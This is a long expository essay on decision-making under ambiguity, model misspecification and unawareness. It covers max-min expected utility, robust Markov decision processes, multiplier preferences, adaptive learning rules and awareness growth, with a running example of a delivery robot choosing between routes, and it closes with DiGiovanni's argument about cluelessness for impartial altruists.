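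A Bayesian has a good answer, though. Suppose a person bets on black and also on "red or yellow" in the same draw. Together, these bets win exactly one prize whatever the colour. If the person pays a dollar to swap black for red, and another dollar to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", the new bets also win exactly one prize, so the person has spent two dollars for nothing. Ellsberg's defenders can say that the person should consider both bets together, and would then keep the money. That seems right, but it means that cautious choices are sensible only when the agent considers its decisions as a whole, which a robot making thousands of small decisions can't easily do.

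### Scoring an act by its worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known rule that fits Ellsberg's choices. The agent keeps a set of distributions, works out an act's expected utility under each and scores the act by the lowest:

V(a) = min EU(a under q), over every q in the set

In the urn, red scores 1/3 and black scores 0, because there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3. The rule, which economists call max-min expected utility, therefore picks the bets that most people pick.

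Suppose the robot's designer has three estimates of the slip rate on the short route: 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The route is worth 7.5, 5 or 0 depending on which is right. Max-min scores the route by its worst case, 0, so the robot takes the long route, which is worth a certain 4. A Bayesian robot that gave the three estimates equal weight would value the short route at 4.17 and take it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had derived expected utility, but they weakened the requirement that causes the trouble in the urn. Under their certainty-independence axiom, a preference between two acts must stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure outcome. It may change when both are mixed with a third gamble, because a gamble can act as a hedge. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on yellow, but a person who tosses a fair coin to choose between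 them has a 1/3 chance however the 60 balls are divided. Under another axiom, uncertainty aversion, such hedging never makes the agent worse off. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms acts as if they held a set of distributions and applied max-min to it.

That theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences, and the set need not match any evidence. The robot needs Wald's older reading, in which the designer supplies the set as a list of models. The robot then gives full weight to every estimate on the list, however weak its source, and ignores all others. It takes the short route if the highest rate on the list is below 1.2% and the long route if it is above, so one careless surveyor who reports 2% can keep it off the short route permanently.

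### Planning many steps against the worst case

A real robot makes a sequence of choices. Engineers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process: in each state the agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A planner solves the task by working backwards. If it knows what each later state is worth, it can value the current one:

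V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, both published in 2005, put max-min inside this equation. The planner proceeds as follows:

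1. For each state and action, the designer supplies a set of possible transition probabilities, such as a range around a measured slip rate.
2. Starting from the end of the task, the planner finds the member of the set that makes each action's prospects worst.
3. It chooses the action whose worst prospects are best, and records them as the value of that state.
4. It moves one step back and repeats. For a task with no fixed end, it keeps updating the values until they settle.

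The method works as if an adversary picked the probabilities in step 2 to hurt the robot. This adversary can normally choose afresh for every state and action, an assumption called rectangularity, which can make the robot far too cautious. Suppose the short route has two halves, and the designer knows that one of them is icy but not which. The slip rate is 0.9% on the icy half and 0.1% on the other, so the total is 1% and the route is worth 5 either way. The planner works backwards from the end of the route. At the halfway point, it assumes a rate of 0.9% for the second half and gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. At the start, it assumes 0.9% for the first half too and gets 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. The robot takes the long route because it has planned for ice on both halves, even though the designer knows that only one is icy.

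Researchers accept this because it keeps the calculation manageable. If the adversary can choose separately everywhere, the planner can find the worst case in each state without tracking what it assumed elsewhere, and planning takes only modestly more computation than usual. If the choices are linked, the value of the second half depends on what the adversary did in the first. The best plan may then depend on the robot's whole history, since a slip in the first half would be evidence that the second is clear. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that, without any such restriction, even finding the worst case for a given plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

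The sets can come from data. If the robot has slipped 10 times in 1,000 crossings, a 95% confidence interval for the slip rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the short route is worth about 1 in the worst case. After 200 slips in 20,000 crossings, the upper end is about 1.15%, the worst case is worth about 4.3, and the robot can use the route. But the interval is reliable only if every crossing has the same chance of a slip. If slips cluster on frosty mornings, no single rate describes the path, and more data will narrow the interval around an average that is wrong on most days.

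### Beyond the list

Lars Peter Hansen, Thomas Sargent and their colleagues think max-min doesn't go far enough. It protects an agent that doesn't know which of its models is right, but only if one of them is. Economists almost never believe that one of their models is right, because they design them as simplifications. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box, who warned scientists not to be "concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad".

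An agent that settles for the least wrong model on the list can still perform badly. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes how this happens in control engineering when a designer fits a simple linear model to a machine and builds a controller from it. If no model of that kind matches the real machine, some error will remain however much data the designer collects, and it may lie in the direction that most affects the controller's performance. The robot, for example, takes the wrong route if it mistakes a 1.3% slip rate for 1%, but its route doesn't change if it mistakes 3.3% for 3%.

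Hansen and Sargent (2001) brought a remedy from control theory into economics. The agent keeps one reference model but asks how its plan would fare under other distributions close to it in relative entropy. For each alternative distribution, the agent adds the act's expected utility to a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the reference model, and it scores the act by the lowest total. Economists call such preferences multiplier preferences. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, quotes a later description of the idea by Hansen, Sargent and co-authors, who use an imaginary malevolent opponent that alters the model within limits to find out where a plan is fragile.

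Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci extended this to a list of several models in 2025:

V(a) = min over all p of [ EU(a under p) + min over q in Q of c(p, q) ]

Q holds the structured models, which the agent can defend on scientific or practical grounds. Every other distribution p belongs to the protective belt of unstructured models, which the agent uses only to test what would happen if the structured models were wrong. The function c(p, q) measures how far p is from a structured model q. The agent gives more weight to unstructured models that are closer to a structured one, so its caution no longer stops abruptly at the edge of Q.

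The most convenient penalty is λ times the relative entropy, where λ is a number the designer chooses. The imaginary opponent can push the slip rate up, but each unit of relative entropy adds λ to the robot's score. A higher λ leads to less distortion, so a high λ represents trust in the models and a low λ represents fear that they are wrong. If λ is infinite, the opponent must choose a model in Q, and the rule becomes max-min over the stated models. If Q also has only one member, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore interpret max-min as the rule for an agent that dislikes ambiguity but does not fear misspecification, even if it knows that its models may all be wrong.

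### The robot's score under doubt

The minimum over all p sounds hard to compute, since there are infinitely many distributions to search. With relative entropy as the cost, a formula does the search automatically and needs only the stated models. For each q in Q the agent calculates

−λ × log( average under q of exp(−u/λ) )

and takes the lowest result. For the robot's single model, with a slip rate of 1%, this simplifies to

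V(short route) = 10 − λ × log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(500/λ))

At λ = 5,000 the short route scores 4.74, slightly below its expected utility of 5, and the robot takes it. At λ = 1,000 the short route scores 3.53 and the robot takes the long route instead. The robot's choice changes at a λ of about 1,400.

The opponent's choice of distribution explains these numbers. At λ = 5,000, the worst distribution after allowing for the penalty has a slip rate of 1.10%. The short route is worth 4.48 at that rate, and the penalty adds 0.26. At λ = 1,000, the opponent raises the rate to 1.64%, which makes the route worth 1.81, and the penalty adds 1.72. At λ = 100, the slip rate reaches 60% and the score is about −81, so a badly chosen λ can make the robot far too cautious. Choosing λ well depends largely on how much the robot gives up by being cautious. The long route scores 4 at every λ, because the robot's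 model gives it no chance of going wrong, and any model that gave it some chance would have infinite relative entropy.

With the three slip rates from before, the short route scores as follows:

| Slip rates in Q | λ = ∞ | λ = 5,000 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% only | 7.50 | 7.37 | 6.76 |
| 1% only | 5.00 | 4.74 | 3.53 |
| 2% only | 0.00 | −0.51 | −2.89 |
| All three, lowest score | 0.00 | −0.51 | −2.89 |
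| All three, average score | 4.17 | 3.87 | 2.47 |

If the list contained only 0.5% and 1%, a max-min robot would score the short route at 5 and take it, because its rule assumes that one of the two rates is right. A robot with λ = 1,000 would score the route at 3.53 and avoid it.

The last row comes from a less severe version of the rule, in which the agent averages the scores instead of taking the lowest. Averaging requires weights on the models, but it is odd to assign probabilities to models that the agent believes are all false. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that a weight should express the agent's belief that a model is the best approximation on the list. If there are no ties, exactly one model is the best approximation, so the weights can sensibly add up to one. This version keeps most of the Bayesian approach while allowing for doubt about every model. At λ = 5,000, it moves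 the robot from the short route, which a plain average values at 4.17, to the long one.

The designer could replace relative entropy with a measure based on squared differences. The score for one model then becomes expected utility minus the variance divided by 2λ, a formula familiar from investment. The short route scores 4.75 at λ = 5,000 and 3.76 at λ = 1,000. The robot makes the same choices at these values as it does with relative entropy, but for λ between about 1,240 and 1,400 it would take different routes under the two measures.

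With a single model, the relative-entropy formula also describes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a stronger dislike of risk, so a sceptic could say the robot is merely timid. The theory separates the two by how the agent treats chances it really does know. Suppose the owner offered the robot a gamble on a certified lottery machine, with the same payoffs as the path and exactly a 1% chance of the loss. A merely timid robot would mark down both the lottery and the path. Under the theory, the robot should value the lottery at the full 5 and mark down only the path, to 3.53, because the path's 1% comes from somebody's model.

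### What the axioms require

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer their rule as advice for rational agents and support it with axioms. They give the agent two rankings of its options. The mental ranking contains only comparisons that the agent could defend to someone else. The other ranking determines what the agent does, and it must cover every choice because the agent has to act. The approach goes back to *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010), which defines a choice as objectively rational if it is better under every distribution the agent considers.

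Two axioms connect the rankings. Under consistency, the agent follows the mental ranking wherever there is one. Under caution, it chooses a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless it can defend the uncertain act. At λ = 5,000, the robot with slip rates of 0.5% and 1% on its list can defend the short route, because that route is worth more than the long route's 4 under both rates. At λ = 1,000, the short route is worth more than 4 under one rate and less under the other, so the robot has no defensible ranking of the two routes and, under caution, takes the long one. The authors prove that an agent satisfies these and several more technical axioms exactly when it uses their rule with some utility function and some cost c.

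The argument depends heavily on the caution axiom, which is easier to accept for a delivery robot than for an ambulance, because an ambulance may have no safe default action. Without the axiom, the agent can combine its scores in other ways, including the average in the table.

A rule that allows for misspecification must violate certainty independence, the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler used for max-min, because any agent that satisfies it has to trust its list completely. The axiom implies that shrinking all the stakes in proportion leaves choices unchanged, but the robot with λ = 1,000 refuses the short route at the original stakes and would take it at a tenth of them. At the smaller stakes, a trip by the short route is worth 1, a slip is worth −50 and the long route is worth 0.4, so the short route is the better choice with a score of 0.49.

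That seems sensible for an agent that doubts its model, because an error in the slip rate matters little when a slip means a loss of 50 and a lot when it means a loss of 500. But it also makes the robot's behaviour depend on how its designer groups its decisions. The robot may accept a hundred small gambles one at a time and reject them as a package, much as the bettor with Ellsberg's urn can go wrong by looking at each bet separately.

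### Learning without trusting the model

The theory so far covers a single decision. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues let their example investor commit to a whole plan at the start, which avoids the question of how caution should change as evidence arrives. An agent that repeats a task thousands of times can't avoid that question, and cautious rules have a weakness here. Suppose the robot's list of possible slip rates contains 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and it slips 40 times in 4,000 trial crossings. The evidence favours 1% over 2% by about 260,000 to one, but plain max-min still scores the short route at 0 because 2% remains on the list.

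A designer could discard models that fit the data much worse than the best one, as in a rule Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2007. This helps the agent choose among its models, but Lanzani points out that it does not help if they are all wrong.

Lanzani sets two modest tests for a learning rule. It should be safe, meaning that in the long run the agent does nearly as well on average as it could have guaranteed whatever happened. It should also be consistent, meaning that if one of the agent's models is right or very nearly right, the agent eventually does nearly as well as if it had known that from the start.

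Maximising expected utility fails the safety test. In Lanzani's example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong bet loses 1 and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%. Because 40% is closer to the truth in relative entropy, a Bayesian agent becomes convinced of it, bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 a round on average.

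A fixed λ doesn't solve the problem. If the true slip rate is 1%, a robot with λ = 1,000 will keep taking the long route, giving up 1 on every trip, even after a million crossings have confirmed its model. If the true rate is 3%, a robot with λ = 5,000 will keep taking the short route and losing 5.

Lanzani's answer is to let the agent's fear depend on how well its models have done. (In his notation λ stands for the fear itself, the inverse of its meaning here.) After t rounds, the agent compares the probability that its best structured model gave to the data with the probability that the best model from a much wider set would have given. The logarithm of the ratio between them, LLR, is zero if the agent's own model explains the data as well as anything could. The agent then sets

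1/λ = LLR / (c × t)

where c is a constant that the designer picks. If the stated models fit, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero, λ grows without limit and the agent comes to behave like an ordinary Bayesian. If none of them fits, the shortfall settles at a positive number, and so does the agent's caution.

Suppose a robot's only model puts the slip rate at 1%, and c = 1. If the true rate is 1%, the robot eventually uses the short route almost all the time and earns about 5 a trip. If the true rate is 3%, steady use of the short route would produce an average shortfall of 0.0132 and push λ down to about 76, far below the 1,400 at which the robot switches to the long route. On the long route everything happens as its model predicts, so the average shortfall falls and the robot's confidence recovers until it tries the short route again and again slips too often. In the long run it takes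 the short route on about 5% of its trips and earns about 3.5 a trip. That is less than the 4 it would earn by always taking the long route, but far better than losing 5 a trip by always taking the short one. A smaller c would bring its earnings closer to 4, but would also keep it off the short route for longer after a run of bad luck when the true rate is 1%.

Lanzani thinks real institutions behave this way. In his main application, a central bank's model omits the fact that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable as well as higher. Cautious policy produces results that fit the model well, so the bank grows confident and turns aggressive. The results then surprise the bank, and it retreats. Sargent and others have documented cycles in monetary policy that look like this, although other explanations are possible. For instance, in a different version of the theory, the cycles come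 from swings in the bank's beliefs about the economy.

He also proves that the speed of adjustment matters. For a broad class of problems and any margin the designer chooses, some value of c makes his rule both safe and consistent to within that margin. In some problems, any rule that reacts systematically faster or slower fails one of the tests. Dividing the shortfall by the square root of t, for example, lets the agent's fear grow without limit whenever its models are even slightly wrong. If such an agent settles on one action, it picks the action that does best in the worst case its models don't rule out entirely. An agent that reacts too slowly ends up trusting whichever of its models is least wrong, as a Bayesian does.

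This is the most convincing reply to the charge that cautious agents can't learn. Gelman and Shalizi wanted statisticians to check their models from outside the Bayesian calculation, and Lanzani's rule builds such a check into the agent's everyday choices. But the proof of safety and consistency holds only if the same model fits best whatever the agent does. The robot meets that condition with one model but not with two. If it starts by favouring a 10% slip rate over 0.5%, it will take the long route, observe no slips and never learn that it was wrong. Lanzani doesn't expect an impatient agent to avoid this failure, but reports that a sufficiently patient one does in an extension of his theory. The theory also assumes that the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay fixed, a strong assumption for a robot on a building site.

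More caution can even make a mistake worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who wrongly believes that a seller's asking price reveals nothing about the quality of the goods. The buyer bids too low, because he doesn't realise that higher bids tend to win better goods. When the data then fail to match his model, he becomes more cautious and bids even further below the best bid, because the safest bid is zero.

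### When other agents are part of the model

A robot's surroundings often include other agents that also learn. Formenti's thesis of August 2026 extends the 2025 rule to games in which players come from large populations, meet repeatedly at random, and see only part of what happened. Earlier theorists of such games looked for a self-confirming equilibrium, a stable state in which each player does what is best given its beliefs, which may be false but which its own experience can't refute. For example, a robot that always takes the long route because it believes the short one is jammed with traffic will never find out if it is wrong.

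Formenti keeps the requirement that experience can't refute the players' beliefs, but has players score their actions with the misspecification rule. He proves that such stable states exist under suitable conditions. Better feedback leaves fewer of them. With a shared traffic log, for example, the robot would soon correct its mistake. In related theories where players fear only ambiguity, a more cautious population always has more stable states, but this doesn't always hold in Formenti's theory.

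He also finds that some ordinary equilibria disappear, even when every player's beliefs are correct. Suppose each trip pairs two robots at random from a large fleet, and the short route is dry but so narrow that two robots that meet on it collide and lose 500 each. If 1.2% of the fleet uses the short route, it is worth 10 − 0.012 × 500 = 4, the same as the long one. No robot gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable state in game theory. Now suppose the robots correctly believe the figure is 1.2% but doubt it, with λ = 1,000. The short route then scores only 2.25, and every robot prefers the long one.

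If they all left, the short route would be empty and worth 10, so that isn't stable either. Formenti defines a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action in use is still best when players allow for errors around the correct belief. In the fleet's equilibrium, about 0.93% of robots take the short route. The route's expected value is then about 5.4, so the robots that take it do better on average than the rest, whose doubts keep them on the long route. Formenti describes only the equilibria and leaves open how players would learn to reach them.

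## The view that unconceived possibilities lie beyond any model

Neither a Bayesian robot nor a cautious one can plan for a barrier missing from its list of possibilities. Some economists, logicians and philosophers conclude that missing possibilities need their own theory. They call the condition unawareness, which Schipper (2014) describes in *Unawareness* as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

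### Unawareness and probability zero

Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a probability of zero. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if a barrier comes down on the next trip, and another pays 100 if no barrier does. A robot that is certain no barrier will come down values the first ticket at 0 and the second at 100, while a robot with no concept of a barrier can't value either. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) uses this difference to define an agent as unaware of an event if its choices ignore both what it would get if the event happened and what it would get if it didn't. The paper's example is an investor who buys a firm without reading the small print. The test is hard to run in practice because anyone who offers the robot the tickets has to mention barriers.

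*Beyond Uncertainty*, a 2021 philosophical study of the subject by Steele and Stefánsson, uses a broader definition. Under it, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could take the possibility into account in the decision at hand, without gathering more evidence or thinking further. The definition therefore counts absent-mindedness as unawareness, along with missing concepts. This suits a planner, because a robot whose route planner never reads the barriers on its map will plan as if it had no concept of a barrier.

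### Why a standard model has no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of possible states of the world. An event, such as a barrier coming down, is the set of states in which it happens, and an agent knows the event if it happens in every state the agent considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked whether such a model could describe someone who has never thought of an event. In one of their examples, the economist Oliver Hart planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. Hart didn't know about the regulations, and didn't know that he didn't know, because the question had never occurred to him.

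They proposed conditions that any account of unawareness should meet. For the robot and the barrier, these are:

- **Plausibility:** if the robot is unaware of the barrier, it doesn't know that one comes down, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know.
- **No knowledge of the specific gap:** the robot never knows that it is unaware of the barrier in particular, though it may suspect that it is missing something.
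- **Unawareness of the gap:** if the robot is unaware of the barrier, it is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models add a fourth condition, necessitation, under which an agent knows anything that is true in every state. All four conditions can hold only if the robot is aware of everything. Let G be the claim "the robot is unaware of the barrier", and suppose G is true in some state.

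1. By the third condition, the robot is unaware of G in that state.
2. By plausibility, applied to G, the robot doesn't know that it doesn't know G.
3. By the second condition, the robot doesn't know G in any state, so "the robot doesn't know G" is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, the robot knows that it doesn't know G, which contradicts step 2.

Some economists had hoped to avoid this trouble by letting an agent overlook its own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues adapt an example from Sherlock Holmes in which a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at canine ones. On a quiet night, Watson fails to conclude that nobody came. He doesn't know that a person broke in, doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on at every level, which looks like unawareness. But the same model implies that Watson is aware that he is unaware of that possibility.

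The problem arises because a standard model treats the agent as understanding the whole set of states. Dekel and colleagues trace this to two assumptions. The first is that every state is a real possibility, so no state merely describes how things look to the agent. The second is that whether an agent knows a claim depends only on the set of states in which the claim is true.

Later models mostly drop the first assumption. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. In the poorer sets, claims about barriers are neither true nor false, because the vocabulary lacks the terms to express them. Step 3 then fails, since "the robot doesn't know G" is no longer true in every state. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1988) drop the second assumption instead. They attach to each state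 a list of the sentences the agent has in mind, so an agent can be aware of one sentence and unaware of another that is true in exactly the same states.

Schipper illustrates the newer models with the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce the value by $20, and the buyer knows that an innovation might add $20, but neither has thought of the other's possibility. The model needs four sets of states: one with both possibilities, one for each person's view, and one with neither, which is how each person imagines the other's view. The owner thinks a share could be worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks it could be worth $100 or $120, so both are happy to trade at $100.

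In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) accept the 1998 proof but reject the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that its conditions are plausible for real situations, but that the proof also imposes them on states included in the model only because the agent can't rule them out. They construct a standard three-state model in which the conditions hold in the real state and the agent is still unaware of something.

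They also prove an impossibility result that avoids this objection. It assumes that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of p and of q, and that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p. A standard model treats "the parcel is late" as the same event as "the parcel is late, and a barrier either comes down or doesn't", so under these assumptions a robot that has thought of lateness counts as having thought of barriers. Fritz and Lederman distinguish three kinds of awareness (attending to something, having the concepts to think of it and being able to process it) and argue that standard models may still work for two of them.

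The disagreement makes little difference to a robot's designer. Both kinds of model describe, from an outside observer's position, what the robot's own model is missing. A designer who knew enough to include the barrier in either one could have included it in the robot's model.

### What should happen to the old probabilities

A more practical question is how an agent should respond when it conceives of a new possibility, a change philosophers call awareness growth. Bayes' rule covers ordinary learning, which rules out some possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest, but it doesn't cover adding possibilities that had no probability before.

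In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, the property that De Morgan's rule and its successors share, as a general rule for awareness growth. The new possibility may take probability from the old ones but must leave their ratios unchanged. Suppose the robot thinks a trip by the short route can end in two ways, "delivered" with probability 99% and "slipped" with probability 1%. A technician then mentions barriers, and the robot comes to believe that one will stop 2% of its trips, at a cost of 200 each time. To keep the ratio at 99 to 1, it must lower "delivered" to 97.02% and "slipped" to 0.98%. The value of the short route falls from 5 to

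10 − 0.0098 × 500 − 0.02 × 200 = 1.1

so the robot switches to the long route, which is worth 4. The rule preserves the ratio but doesn't supply the 2%, and the choice depends on that figure. If the robot thought a barrier would stop fewer than about 0.5% of trips, it would stay on the short route.

Steele and Stefánsson reject even the part about ratios. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with friendship, although you had already considered both. Elmitt's 2023 review of *Beyond Uncertainty* generalizes the objection to any case where the new possibility is evidence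 about the old ones.

The effect can be large. Suppose the robot starts with even odds between slip rates of 1% and 3%, and its log records 12 failures in 400 trips but not their causes. If slips are the only cause it can think of, the odds are about 190 to 1 in favour of 3%. Then the technician mentions barriers, and the robot assigns a 10% probability to a barrier that stops 2% of trips. A 1% slip rate and a barrier would together explain the log well, so the odds in favour of 3% fall to about 9 to 1. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 190 to 1. If the owner then confirms that the barrier exists, the odds become about 7 to 1 in favour of 1%.

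Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, add that an agent can learn from the mere fact that it had missed a possibility. For example, someone who feels fully informed may decide that a colleague who behaves oddly is irrational. If they then discover a relevant fact they had never considered, they should think it more likely that the colleague had good reasons, whatever the fact is. In Halpern and Piermont's theory, an agent reserves places in its model for propositions it can't yet name, and fills them in as it makes discoveries.

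Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, tries to keep the sound part of the rule. For example, a patient might give disease A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then says that C comes in two variants, and that tests have ruled one of them out. This isn't evidence against A or B, so A should stay twice as likely as B, but C should become less likely relative to both. If the patient splits C's probability evenly between its variants, the new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. The theory doesn't require an even split, so A could end up anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3. Some discoveries divide every old possibility, and then the theory requires only that anything with a probability of zero keeps it.

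Steele and Stefánsson have a deeper objection to any general rule of this kind. In their model, an agent's concepts determine what its possibilities are, so a new concept can change all of them. Once the robot knows about barriers, for example, the entry "no slip" no longer describes only good trips. They think any of the old probabilities may then need to change.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), Chloé de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth without amendment, and that critics are wrong to dismiss catch-all propositions as defective. Suppose the robot's list had included "anything else" at 5%. After the technician's remark, the robot could split that entry into 2% for barriers and 3% for the rest, and treat the new entries like any others. Her argument seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but the planner would still not have known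 how bad the outcomes in that 5% would be.

### Expecting to be surprised

*Beyond Uncertainty* is mainly about the puzzle that an agent can't predict what it will become aware of, because predicting it would mean having already thought of it. But people learn which situations tend to bring surprises, so they can predict that their awareness will grow. Steele and Stefánsson argue that predicting this growth is enough for planning and requires only modest changes to Bayesian decision theory.

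In one proposal, a planner lists the most detailed events it can think of and adds an entry marked "??" for contingencies it suspects it is missing. It can then maximise expected utility in the usual way if certain basic conditions are met. The proposal also includes a norm called Awareness Reflection, under which an agent's current probabilities should match the average of those it expects to have once its awareness has grown. A second norm applies the same requirement to preferences.

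Suppose the owner has moved the robot to 20 new sites. At eight of them, something nobody had thought of turned up in the first month and reduced the estimated value of the short route from 5 to 1. At the other 12, the estimate stayed at 5. At its 21st site, the robot should value the short route at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 and take the long route. It can make this choice without knowing what the surprise might be. If surprises had turned up at only three of the 20 sites, the short route would be worth 4.4 and the robot should take it.

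The same reasoning can favour waiting, or testing an action on a small scale first. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The moth controlled the cactus, but some of the other species Australia introduced to control pests caused harm. A conservationist who knew this record could see the case for testing a new insect in an enclosure without having to imagine how that particular insect might go wrong.

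This method depends on having a record of comparable situations. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and there are no comparable earlier cases to consult. Elmitt notes that the norms are for agents who anticipate rather specific kinds of awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson accept that awareness growth can have radical and unpredictable effects on an agent's beliefs. They describe their theory as one step beyond ordinary uncertainty and offer it mainly as a standard for judging whether an agent is rational, though the agent may not always be able to apply it.

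### Searching for unknown actions

An agent can also be unaware of some of its options. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the main alternative was imported coal. Steele and Stefánsson point out that officials couldn't have considered large-scale wind or solar power. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) study an agent that knows it may be missing options and can look for them.

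The model is a Markov decision process with an added action called "explore". When the agent explores, it may discover a new action. Otherwise it stays in the same state and has used up a turn. D(t) is the chance that the t-th attempt succeeds, given that one action remains hidden and every earlier attempt has failed. D(t) rises for someone feeling for the power button on a phone, because there are fewer places left to try. It stays constant for someone who tries combinations at random, and falls for a mathematician who begins to suspect that there is no proof to find.

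Whether the agent can learn to act nearly optimally depends on the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … If it grows without limit, the agent can. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the agent can't, provided the hidden action is better than the ones it knows. This is because the chance that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t))

and this product shrinks to zero only if the sum is infinite. Three discovery rates show the difference:

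| Chance of success on attempt t | Still undiscovered after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

The last row is an example from Halpern and colleagues. The first attempt has a 25% chance of success, higher than in the first row, but the chances then fall so fast that the agent will probably never find the missing action, however long it searches. This holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and knows that action's value. If the robot's best known route is worth 4 and a hidden one is worth 8, no strategy can give an expected return above 6.

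Even an infinite sum may grow too slowly to help. In the second row, the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, and the agent can learn in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. If the sum grew only like the logarithm of the logarithm, the time would be exponential, and the agent might need about 10⁴³ attempts to reduce the chance of missing the action to 1%.

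When learning is possible, their algorithm, URMAX, learns about as efficiently as possible. It explores each state until the sum of the discovery chances passes a threshold, then stops exploring there. With ten states, a constant discovery chance of 1% and a permitted failure rate of 5%, this takes 669 attempts per state. The algorithm doesn't need to be given the number of states or actions, because it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them.

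But the agent needs to know D, which is a demanding requirement when it doesn't know what it is looking for. Halpern and colleagues mention learning to fly a helicopter, where the designer can divide the possible control settings into a finite set and try them at random. D is constant here only because someone already understands the space the agent is searching.

The theorem is also more about missing actions than missing dangers. Halpern and colleagues say that unknown states cause no major problems, because an agent that reaches one can add it to its model. But the robot would discover the barrier by being underneath it, and could be crushed. The theorem's guarantee concerns long-run average reward, in which the loss from one such discovery disappears, though that loss may still matter to the robot's owner.

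### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a much more sweeping conclusion in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, have no grounds for thinking that any strategy has better consequences overall than any other.

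DiGiovanni starts from the hypotheses a person can think of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", together with a catch-all for the rest. Each hypothesis covers many futures. A misaligned AI that takes over might turn everything in reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the resources. One reasonable set of weights gives the first outcome 80% and the second 20%, and another reverses them. Since nothing favours either set, DiGiovanni keeps both, along with every other defensible set, and calculates a strategy's expected value under each. One strategy is better than another only if it does better under all of them.

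Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the same unanimity test but rely on caution to decide the cases it leaves open. DiGiovanni adds no tiebreaker, so he treats two strategies as incomparable when the test doesn't rank them. He also rejects averaging over the sets of weights, because that would bring back the arbitrary precision he is trying to avoid.

He gives two reasons to expect no answer when the stakes extend across the whole future. The first is that even detailed hypotheses are too coarse to show whether a strategy's benefits outweigh its harms. The second is that the considerations people have thought of may be a biased sample, because people notice what interests them or what makes their plans look good. In his example, research on controlling AI systems changes the chance that AI permanently disempowers humans by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The research could raise the chance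 by making AI companies complacent, for instance. He says that he made these figures up and that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises and answers its critics. The premises are:

- An impartial preference between two actions needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would find one action better.
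- Someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no such reason.
- Everyone's understanding of the consequences across the whole future is that coarse.

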